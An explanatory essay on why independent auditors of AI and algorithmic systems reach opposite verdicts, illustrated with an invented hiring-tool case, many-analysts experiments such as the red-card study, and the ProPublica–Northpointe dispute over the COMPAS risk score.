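# When independent auditors reach opposite conclusions about the same AI system

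## What goes into an audit verdict

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system that ends in a published verdict, such as that a hiring tool is biased or that a model is safe to release. The auditor is usually someone other than the system's builder. Two competent auditors can examine the same system, sometimes using the same data, and publish opposite verdicts. Regulators, buyers and the people the system affects then have to decide which auditor to believe. One auditor may be incompetent or dishonest, but there are other possible explanations for the disagreement.

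Developers audit their own systems with internal teams, mostly before release. Companies also hire outside firms, and New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion. In the European Union, member states designate "notified bodies", independent organisations that check whether certain high-risk systems comply with the AI Act (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). Government institutes test language models. Academics, civil-society groups and journalists audit from the outside, often with no more access than an ordinary user. Journalists seldom call their investigations audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who have carried out audits under the New York law, reports that some scholars reserve the word for examiners with formal access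 to the system. The wider sense suits the study of disagreements, since a newspaper's verdict can contradict a hired firm's.

AI auditors have to decide a great deal for themselves because they mostly lack the detailed common standards that financial auditors use. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that respondents to its request for public comment disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on the criteria. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

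### From the question to the wording

An analytic choice is a decision between question and verdict that another competent auditor could make differently. Auditors first diverge in how they interpret the question. "Is this hiring tool biased?" could mean whether women get through at a lower rate than men, or whether the tool treats a man and a woman with the same record alike. One of these is much easier to compute, so an auditor may be tempted to answer it in place of the other. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this "target substitution", in which the analyst replaces a difficult question with a more tractable one that differs in substance, and a polished answer hides the swap.

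The auditor next chooses the estimand, the exact quantity that the analysis tries to measure. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to state it separately from any statistical model, so that readers can judge it before they judge the method. For example, an auditor who has decided to compare selection rates could measure the rate at which applicants reach an interview or the rate at which they get the job. An auditor under the New York law has to judge which of these suits the tool.

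Tests of language models have the same gap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, labels tasks by how long they take people and publishes "50% time horizons" for AI models. A model's horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) distinguishes the estimand, which is the 50% horizon on METR's particular set of tasks, from the construct people want to know about, which is skill at software development. Readers may treat the horizon as a measure of that skill, but doing so requires separate evidence, for instance that human working time predicts which tasks an AI fails.

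Then the auditor decides which data to count. Employers' files contain duplicates, withdrawn applications, half-finished forms and records of people who did not state their sex. Language-model tests can contain questions that may have appeared in the model's training data. Some auditors would drop them and others would keep them with a warning.

An auditor may be able to assess a hiring tool already in use from the log of its decisions, but a language model has to be run. The result then depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort the auditor uses to draw out what the model can do. Giving every model an identical prompt keeps the comparison even, while searching for the prompt that suits each model best gets closer to what each one is capable of. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine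 countries and the European Union, allows either approach, depending on what the auditor wants to learn. It also lists settings that auditors should record because they can change the result, including the model's reasoning effort, whether its safeguards are on, and which company's servers it runs on.

Scoring turns outputs into marks. A short program can check a numerical answer. For an essay or a piece of advice, the auditor may use human graders or a second language model with a marking scheme. The model is cheaper, but its marks need to be checked against those of human graders on a sample.

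Auditors combine many marks into one figure, and the method they use can change that figure greatly. If a model solves a certain problem on 30% of its attempts, its average score on that problem is 0.3. Its expected score is 0.97 under pass@10, which gives credit if any of ten attempts succeeds, because ten independent attempts all fail only about 3% of the time. An auditor has good reason to prefer pass@10 when worried about an attacker with unlimited retries, and the average when advising a business that will use the first answer.

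Auditors need a threshold to turn a figure into a verdict, and they also differ in the kind they use. Some look at the size of a gap, others at whether chance could explain it. The last step is wording the verdict. "The model can do graduate-level science" is an inference from a result such as "The model answered 80% of these graduate-level science questions." Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators routinely present such inferences as if they were direct measurements, without stating the theory of capability behind them.

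### Three verdicts on one hiring tool

An invented case shows how little it takes for auditors to reach opposite conclusions. An employer's tool screens 200 applications, 100 from men and 100 from women, and selects 60 of the men and 47 of the women. Three auditors, Ames, Boyd and Cole, receive the same file.

Ames computes the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. For women it is 0.47 / 0.60, or 0.78. Ames compares this with the four-fifths rule from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission et al., 1978). Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women is below that threshold, so Ames reports that the tool fails.

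Boyd notices that five of the women's applications are incomplete and that the tool selected none of them, while all of the men's applications are complete. Boyd reasons that nobody could have assessed the five incomplete forms properly, so they are not evidence of how the tool treats women. Without them, the women's rate is 47 / 95, or 0.495, and the impact ratio is 0.82, so Boyd reports that the tool passes.

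Cole keeps all 200 applications and runs a two-proportion test, which gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool's underlying rates for men and women were equal. The overall selection rate is 107 / 200, or 0.535. The standard error of the gap, the typical size of a purely accidental difference, is then

√(0.535 × 0.465 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071.

The observed gap of 0.13 is 1.84 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. Researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05, so Cole reports no significant difference between men and women.

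Ames, Boyd and Cole could all cite the same paragraph of the guidelines, which contains the four-fifths threshold and exceptions to it. A gap large enough to fail the threshold may not amount to adverse impact if the differences are "based on small numbers and are not statistically significant", and a smaller gap may amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The paragraph also lets the agencies consider results over a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

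None of the three has a strong case on these data alone. If the tool had selected one more woman, Ames's ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the tool would have passed. Boyd needed to drop only three of the five forms to reach a passing ratio, and whether dropping them was justified depends on why they were incomplete, which the file doesn't show. If the online form rejected anyone with a gap in their employment history, and more women than men had such gaps, then excluding those forms removes part of the disadvantage the audit was meant to find. Cole found no significant difference, but that doesn't establish that the selection rates are equal. A 95% confidence interval, the usual margin of error, puts the impact ratio anywhere from about 0.60 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with both a severe disadvantage for women and none.

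The rule's legal standing is in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. In July the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of its part of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers would still have reason to compute the ratio. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) pointed out that liability for disparate impact would outlast the guidelines. New York's law also calls for the disclosure of impact ratios.

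### Sampling error and nonstandard error

Cole's doubt is about sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from observing only some of the possible cases. A different 200 applicants would have produced somewhat different counts. More data reduces this error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many applicants would make the margin of error a tenth as wide.

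Ames and Boyd have the same 200 applications but arrive at 0.78 and 0.82. The spread of results among analysts who study the same question with the same data is called nonstandard error. Researchers have measured it by giving one dataset to many independent teams. It comes from the analysts' choices, so a larger sample does not eliminate it.

In the invented case, more applicants would rule out Cole's verdict but would not resolve the disagreement between Ames and Boyd. If the tool screened 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with the same selection rates and share of incomplete forms, Cole's p-value would fall below one in a million, and Cole could no longer report "no significant difference". With 100,000 of each, Ames's 95% interval would run from 0.777 to 0.790 and Boyd's from 0.818 to 0.831. With 200 applicants, the two intervals overlapped almost entirely, and a cautious reader could have concluded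 that the audits didn't conflict. With 200,000, the intervals would no longer overlap, and Ames would be certain that the tool fails while Boyd would be certain that it passes.

The sample in a language-model test is a set of questions, and the sampling error depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. NIST's *New Report* (2026), on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The headline percentage may be nearly identical for both, but the margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because it includes the chance variation in which questions went into the test. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Running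 each question several times averages out a model's inconsistency between attempts, but only adding questions can reduce the uncertainty in generalized accuracy that comes from the choice of questions.

None of these intervals covers nonstandard error. Ames's margin of error depends on how Ames treated the incomplete forms. Jo and Wilson found in experiments that a model's reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. A narrow interval around a published score is therefore weak evidence that another evaluator would have reported a score inside it.

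### Four kinds of conflict

Sometimes one side has made a mistake. Auditors who adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score will overstate what a model can do. The International Network ranks this among the most common and consequential errors in elicitation. Others test a model through faulty server software and mistake the resulting poor answers for the model's real ability. Cole's sentence about significance is correct, but if Cole had written that the tool treats men and women equally, that would have been a mistake, and pointing it out should end the argument.

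Auditors may also disagree because they examined different versions or settings of a system under the same name. Vendors retrain their tools, and employers change the pass mark. A new pass mark can bring a tool into line with the four-fifths rule without changing how it ranks anybody. For example, if the tool now passes 80 men and 70 women from groups of equal size, the impact ratio is 0.88, which is above the 0.8 threshold. With language models, the difference can be invisible from outside, since two companies may serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities.

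Auditors can also use the same word to answer different questions. Suppose the employer interviews everyone whom the tool selected, then hires 30 of the 60 men and 28 of the 47 women. An auditor of the screening tool finds a ratio of 0.78, while an auditor of the whole hiring process finds 0.28 / 0.30, or 0.93. "Biased" is then accurate for the tool, and "not biased" is accurate for the whole process. Law and policy determine which finding counts. Under the 1978 guidelines, the agencies would usually have looked at the whole process and taken no action over the tool. Ames and Cole are arguably answering different questions too, since Ames describes what happened to these 200 people and Cole asks what the tool would do to the next 200.

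In the remaining case, auditors apply different defensible methods to the same question. Ames and Boyd seem to be a clear example, but the file can't show whether they meant to study the same population. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring what AI-generated answers mention, explains why this matters. If the analyst fixed the population in advance, changing the sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but not necessarily the target. The target does change if the population is defined by the sample itself. So if both auditors set out to measure the tool's effect on everyone who applied, they disagree about method, and one of them may have the better argument about those five forms. If Boyd meant to study only completed applications, they were measuring different things. A note of the intended population, written before Boyd opened the file, would show which is true.

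## The red-card study and other many-analysts experiments

Ames and Boyd are invented, but researchers have run the same experiment with real people. The best-known of these many-analysts studies come from psychology, sociology, neuroscience and finance.

### Twenty-nine teams and one question about referees

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned than light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and the referees they had met over their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows paired one player with one referee and recorded how many matches they had shared and how many red cards the referee had given the player. Two raters who did not know the research question scored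 skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale.

Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players received significantly more red cards, nine found no significant relationship, and none found a significant effect in the other direction. If a league had hired two of these teams at random, there would have been a 44% chance that one found a significant effect and the other did not.

The organisers converted every result to an odds ratio, in this case the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Players received about four red cards per thousand games, so the median amounts to roughly one extra card per thousand.

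The estimates were less scattered than that range suggests, since 19 of the 29 fell between 1.2 and 1.5. Five of the teams also show that the verdicts followed the estimates less closely than one might expect.

| Team | Main method | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 | No |
| 10 | Multilevel regression | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | Yes |
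| 6 | Linear probability model | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | No |
| 30 | Logistic regression | 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | Yes |
| 27 | Poisson regression | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | No |

Teams 6 and 30 estimated the same odds ratio but reached different conclusions, because Team 6's margin of error was much wider. Team 10 reported a statistically significant effect of 3%. Team 27 had the largest estimate, but its confidence interval was so wide that it ruled out almost no plausible effect size.

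Much of the variety came from the covariates, the other characteristics each research team adjusted for. Defenders may get more red cards than strikers, for example, so a team might compare only players in similar positions. Twenty teams adjusted for position, eleven for height and four for the player's club, while three adjusted for nothing beyond the number of games. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. They also chose different statistical models. Fifteen used logistic models, designed for yes-or-no outcomes, and their median odds ratio was 1.34. The six that used Poisson models, designed for counts, had a median of 1.36, and the six that used linear models had a median of 1.21.

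After the first round, the organisers circulated descriptions of every team's methods without the results, and each team received comments from about five others before submitting a final analysis. The teams then saw all the results and argued about them by email. The leader of Team 10 noticed that adjusting for club and league might explain why some teams had found nothing significant. The file recorded each player's club and league only once, when the data were collected, but the red cards covered whole careers. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, then let each team decide which version to keep. One co-author, Molden, objected that 150 to 200 players per league moved every year, and called using the variables "a major analytic mistake, not a defensible analytic choice". The participants still disagreed about whether this was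 an error or a matter of judgement, even though they had the same file and could read each other's methods.

The teams' expertise explained little of the variation in their estimates. The nine teams with the strongest credentials found a significant effect somewhat more often than the rest (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied just as much. Analyses that other teams had rated highly gave much the same results as those they had rated poorly. Specialists later checked each analysis for seven possible statistical problems and found no relationship between the number of problems and the size of the estimate.

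The organisers also asked team leaders at four points how likely they thought the effect was. The beliefs they held before seeing the data correlated at only 0.14 with the effect their team eventually reported. By the final report the correlation was 0.43, which suggests that the analysis changed leaders' beliefs more than it was shaped by them. But with only 29 teams, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so prior beliefs could have had a moderate influence.

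By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that the data showed a positive relationship with an unknown cause. They agreed much less that referee bias was the likely cause, rating that explanation an average of 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint. An auditor who wrote "referees are biased" would have gone further than most of the analysts.

### Was the question too vague?

Two sociologists at LMU Munich reanalysed the data in 2021 and argued that the teams' results differed mainly because the research question was ambiguous, which led teams to estimate different quantities. "Are dark-skinned players more likely to receive red cards?" could refer to the raw difference, in which case a team should not adjust for anything. It could also refer to racial bias, in which case a team should adjust for position and other legitimate reasons why some players get more cards. From the teams' reports,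 the sociologists concluded that some had read it the first way and some the second, while others had looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few had tried unorthodox methods to add variety to the crowd's findings.

To test this, the sociologists settled on the question about racial bias and ran a multiverse analysis, which tries every reasonable combination of analytic choices. Their 486 models gave a median odds ratio of 1.28, and every estimate was above 1. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams.

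The comparison exaggerates the improvement. Two extreme teams account for most of the 0.45, and without them the figure is about 0.18. Also, the same two people ran all 486 models on one cleaned file, so the models' spread leaves out the coding errors and differences in data preparation that arise among independent teams. Even so, the spread fell by about two-thirds. Among the ten original teams that clearly set out to study racial bias, the standard deviation was 0.10. A more precise question would probably have brought the estimates much closer together.

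It would not have settled the verdict, though. The effect was statistically significant in 68% of the 486 models, almost the same as the 69% of teams that found a significant effect in the original experiment. The effect is close to the limit of what the data can detect, so a small change in the estimate or its margin of error can change whether it is statistically significant. The most influential choice was again whether to adjust for club.

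The sociologists also doubted the answer their models agreed on. They calculated that an unrecorded factor correlated at 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make the effect insignificant. Minutes played could be such a factor, because the data recorded only the number of games. None of the 486 models included minutes played, so their agreement could not show that it was unimportant.

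Other experiments better test how much a precise question helps. Silberzahn and colleagues described a follow-up with a looser question, about how gender and status affect participation in intellectual debates. More than 40 analysts chose their own measures of status, such as job rank or citations. Some found significant effects in opposite directions, which did not happen in the red-card study.

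In an economics experiment, 146 teams estimated the effect of a policy three times, with less freedom each time. On the first attempt, with few constraints, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. The organisers then prescribed a research design, and the span rose to 4.0 points, largely because teams did not follow the design exactly. On the third attempt, the teams also received data cleaned by the organisers, and the span fell to 2.4 points. Together, specifying the design and cleaning the data removed only about a quarter of the original spread.

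### The size of nonstandard errors

Neuroscientists testing more specific hypotheses than the red-card question also disagreed. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of people deciding whether to accept gambles and asked them to test nine hypotheses, each naming a brain region and a direction of effect. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of reforms in research. About 84% of the teams reported a significant result for one hypothesis, about 6% did for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% did for each of the remaining five. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

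Before deciding which brain activity counted as significant, those teams often had highly correlated statistical maps, even when their verdicts later differed. Pooling the maps across teams also produced a consensus about which regions were active. The disagreement was therefore partly about thresholds, as it was for Teams 6 and 30 in the red-card study.

The clearest comparison between nonstandard error and ordinary sampling error comes from finance. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams 720 million trade records from a European futures market, covering 2002 to 2018. The teams tested six hypotheses about annual trends. The first was that market efficiency, roughly how closely prices follow a random walk, had not changed. Each team had to choose its own measure and report the average yearly change with a standard error.

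The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year. Menkveld and colleagues defined the nonstandard error as the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, which was 6.7 percentage points. They chose this measure because it ignores extreme values, and one team had reported an annual change of +74,491%. The median standard error was 2.5 points. If the estimates had varied only through normally distributed sampling error, the interquartile range would have been 1.35 times the standard error, or 3.4 points, which is about half the range observed.

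The same calculation for the red-card study gives a smaller ratio. The middle half of the 29 odds ratios runs from 1.21 to 1.39, a width of 0.18. One team with the median estimate of 1.31 had a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.57, which implies that sampling error alone would give the middle half a width of about 0.16. So in both experiments, an analyst who reported only the standard error would have left out the uncertainty from variation between analysts, which was at least as large as the uncertainty from sampling.

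The finance experiment also gives some support to the objection about vague questions. Teams' results varied less on hypotheses that required fewer decisions, such as the one about clients' share of trading volume, which the records labelled directly, but they still differed on all six hypotheses. On market efficiency, teams that compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find that efficiency had declined, while some that compared them over days and months found that it had improved.

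The quality of a team's work mattered more here than in the red-card study. The spread was 25% smaller when a team's results were one standard deviation more reproducible from its code, and 33% smaller when outside reviewers rated the work one standard deviation higher. Credentials predicted the spread less consistently. *Nonstandard Errors II*, a blog post about the project (Menkveld, 2022), reports that the spread was 19% smaller for teams that included a senior academic but 26% larger with a one-standard-deviation increase in top publications.

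Feedback also brought the teams' estimates closer together. The teams first received comments from two anonymous reviewers, then read the five highest-rated papers, and finally could revise their estimates without supplying code to support them. Over the whole process, the nonstandard error fell by 47%. Some of that convergence may be imitation, since the teams could simply adopt the results they had read. Nobody knew the true trend, so the experiment can't show whether the teams also became more accurate.

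### What recorded choices and prior beliefs explain

If analytic choices cause the spread in results, a complete list of those choices should explain it. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to make such a list in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, collected in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, along with immigrant numbers for each country. They could add outside data, so their datasets sometimes differed.

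71 teams submitted numerical results from 1,253 models. With each team given equal weight, about a quarter of the results were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. The teams drew 89 conclusions in all, because some drew separate ones for the two measures of immigration. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the hypothesis could not be tested with the data.

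The organisers read the teams' code and identified 166 decisions, of which 107 were common enough to analyse. The decisions in their preferred model explained only 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results. The researchers' characteristics explained at most another 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues concluded that research contains "a hidden universe" of small choices that analysts may not notice making.

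Interactions between known choices can explain part of the gap. Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 models from 23 known decisions. Only those decisions could make the simulated results differ, yet they explained just 16% of the variation. The effect of one choice can depend on several others, and a regression on a list of choices will miss most of those combinations. A low figure therefore does not necessarily mean that unrecorded choices were responsible. Some of the spread also came from mistakes, and several teams changed their results after the organisers could not reproduce them from the code.

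Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, raised a version of the vague-question objection. The experiment had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, in areas as different as jobs, health care and housing. Engzell argued that the teams had tested several hypotheses, so their answers could differ without contradicting each other. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but said they had meant to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which a researcher has a general hypothesis and some data that seem suitable. Both points are valid. Engzell's explains some of the variation among the 1,253 models, but a reader who wanted to know whether immigration erodes support for social policy would still have received conflicting answers from the teams.

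The organisers had surveyed participants' attitudes to immigration beforehand, and in 2022 they reported no significant relationship between those attitudes and the results. But Breznau and the economist George Borjas later found that teams whose members favoured immigration tended to estimate that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, while teams whose members opposed it tended to estimate more negative ones. The teams with the strongest views in either direction also tended to use models that other participants had rated lower.

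Two analyses of the same experiment, with an author in common, thus disagree about whether beliefs matter. The later result deserves attention because the earlier analysis only failed to find a relationship, which is weaker evidence than showing that none exists. The later result is not conclusive, since participants' views were not randomly assigned and teams with different politics may have differed in other ways. For audits, the safest reading is that prior views can influence an analyst on a politically charged question, but analysts can disagree without that influence.

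### A random sample of published findings

The organisers of these experiments chose their topics and may have picked ones on which analysts were especially likely to disagree. A much larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), avoided this problem by taking a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each study. Nearly 500 analysts took part, according to the Max Planck Society's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026).

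Only 34% of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the one the original study published. With a tolerance four times as wide, the share rose to 57%. A larger share, 74%, reached the same conclusion as the original study. Most of the rest found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction.

These rates compare each reanalysis with a published claim, so they don't give the chance that two new analysts would agree. They do suggest that analysts often differ on the size of an effect and fairly often on whether there is one, but seldom find significant effects in opposite directions. The red-card results fit this pattern, but those of the immigration study, which had a broad hypothesis and many possible outcomes, do not.

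### From research teams to AI auditors

An AI auditor's task is similar enough for the main finding to apply. Auditors may also underestimate how much their verdicts would differ. Menkveld and colleagues paid their teams for accurate guesses about how much the results would vary, and most guessed too low.

The rates measured in these experiments, including the 44% from the red-card study, are not estimates for hiring tools. Silberzahn and colleagues expected analytic choices to matter most in complex data with many possible covariates. An auditor who calculates an impact ratio under New York's law follows a prescribed formula and makes far fewer decisions. Neither Ames nor Boyd had to choose among 21 sets of covariates, though they could still disagree over five incomplete forms.

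The research teams also had no client, and in the immigration and finance experiments, everyone who completed the work was guaranteed co-authorship whatever they found. A hired auditor may want another contract, and a campaigning organisation may want a striking result. Either motive could lead them to favour one defensible choice over another, which would bias their results in a particular direction, in addition to the scatter that the experiments measured. But auditors' findings might also vary less, because an auditor who expects to defend a report before a regulator has good reason to use conventional methods, whereas some red-card teams used methods that they would not have submitted to a journal.

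The larger difference from language model testing is that every red-card team started from the same 146,028 rows of data. Two auditors of a language model can also use different elicitation methods, which gives them different outputs before any statistical analysis begins. None of these experiments measured how much disagreement that adds.

Team 10's leader could trace some of the disagreement to club and league because the teams had shared their methods and could rerun their models on a common file. Auditors often don't share this much. When two auditors publish only their verdicts, or work from records they cannot show each other, an outsider cannot trace their disagreement this way.

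## Was the COMPAS risk score racially biased?

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica and the software company Northpointe analysed the same records and reached opposite conclusions about whether the COMPAS risk score was racially biased. ProPublica published its data and code, so other researchers could find out why the two disagreed.

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they entered jail, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including the risk of committing another crime. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

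Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) wrote in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* that the software was "biased against blacks". Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion "unequivocally".

### One table, divided two ways

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They used names and dates of birth to match these people to criminal records up to 1 April 2016. In a check of 400 random cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and missed court dates. Northpointe and the later analysts used the same measure, so "reoffended" in all their figures means "arrested again".

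For the main comparison, ProPublica used 7,214 people and treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a higher score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low score, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. COMPAS therefore overstated risk more often for Black defendants and understated it more often for white defendants.

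Northpointe objected that ProPublica's error rates ignored base rates, the rates at which the two groups reoffended. It instead grouped people by their score and used predictive values. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, is 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants in ProPublica's table. A higher score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, and Northpointe concluded that COMPAS was equally accurate for both.

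The match was only approximate. Flagged Black defendants reoffended more often than flagged white defendants by four percentage points, and a two-proportion test like Cole's gives that gap a p-value of 0.05, right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Among people with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. By Northpointe's measure, then, COMPAS was if anything lenient towards Black defendants, contrary to ProPublica's conclusion.

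ProPublica had published the predictive values itself, but the first version of its method page, by Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), gave them as the rates at which the algorithm "made mistakes". The values, 63% and 59%, were the rates at which its predictions of reoffending came true. Readers of that version would therefore have seen Northpointe's best evidence presented as error rates. The current page describes the values correctly.

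### Two regressions in opposite directions

ProPublica also asked whether Black defendants got higher scores than comparable white defendants. It ran a regression on 6,172 people, adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. That figure applies to the model's reference person, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, facing a felony charge, who did not reoffend. His chance of a medium or high score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. The model implies a smaller relative difference for people who were already likely to get a medium or high score.

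In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reversed ProPublica's regression, predicting reoffending from the score. They took their standard from educational and psychological testing, where a test is free of predictive bias if a given score corresponds to the same outcome in every group. Their sample was the 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's regression file. They used the full ten-point score, so their main test needed no cut-off.

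Each extra point on the scale was associated with 30% higher odds of reoffending. After accounting for the score, being Black made no significant difference to those odds (an odds ratio of 1.09), and the odds rose with the score about as steeply for Black and white defendants. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% of the time among white defendants, where guessing would give 50%. Flores and colleagues found no evidence of racial bias, and said they were not advocating COMPAS or its use in sentencing.

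Several of the objections from Flores and colleagues concerned ProPublica's competence and can be checked. For example, they correctly objected that ProPublica had read too much into a test of whether the score worked differently by race. ProPublica concluded that the score "is performing differently among racial subgroups", even though the relevant p-values were just under 0.06 in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

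They also objected, less convincingly, that ProPublica had tested the score on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed it for people on probation or parole. ProPublica chose people awaiting trial because the county mainly used the score on them. If the score was unsuitable for them, the county was at fault for using it that way, which is a good reason for an audit.

Northpointe and Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's cut-off, which grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica based this choice on Northpointe's own guide, which said that supervision agencies were more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. Flores and colleagues recalculated the error rates with each cut-off and reported "a somewhat different pattern". In their tables, the false positive rates are 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants with ProPublica's cut-off,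 and 14% and 5% when only high scores count. The absolute gap shrinks, but the ratio grows from about two to about three. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, later tried every possible cut-off and found unequal error rates across the range, so the choice of cut-off did not create the disparity.

ProPublica published a point-by-point reply to Northpointe that gave two answers to the objection about base rates. The first was that its regression had already adjusted for reoffending. But adding the outcome to a regression means comparing the scores of people with the same outcome, as error rates also do, so it does not answer the objection.

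ProPublica also answered with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often reoffenders get a higher score than non-reoffenders do. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and white defendants started from lower odds. Their odds rose from 0.65 to 1.45, while Black defendants' odds rose from 1.06 to 1.70.

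### Why both sets of figures can be right

A short piece of algebra connects the two sides' statistics. Suppose a group has N people and a share p of them reoffend. FPR and FNR stand for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. The tool correctly flags

p × (1 − FNR) × N

people who reoffend, and wrongly flags

(1 − p) × FPR × N

people who do not. Among everyone flagged, a share PPV reoffend and a share 1 − PPV do not, so the wrong flags divided by the correct flags must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore

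(1 − p) × FPR = (1 − PPV)/PPV × p × (1 − FNR),

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories. ProPublica's figures for Black defendants give

0.514/0.486 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72 ≈ 0.45,

and those for white defendants give

0.394/0.606 × 0.41/0.59 × 0.52 ≈ 0.23.

The first term, the odds of reoffending, is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, and adjusting the software cannot change it. If Northpointe had built a tool with a predictive value of 63% and a false negative rate of 28% for both groups, its false positive rates would still have been 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants.

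If the error rates were equal, flagged white defendants would be less likely to reoffend than flagged Black defendants. With both groups at the overall rates in ProPublica's data (32% for false positives and 37% for false negatives), 56% of flagged white defendants would reoffend, compared with 67% of flagged Black defendants. An auditor using Northpointe's measure could then report that the tool was biased against white people. The county could roughly equalise the error rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but it would then treat people with the same score differently because of their race.

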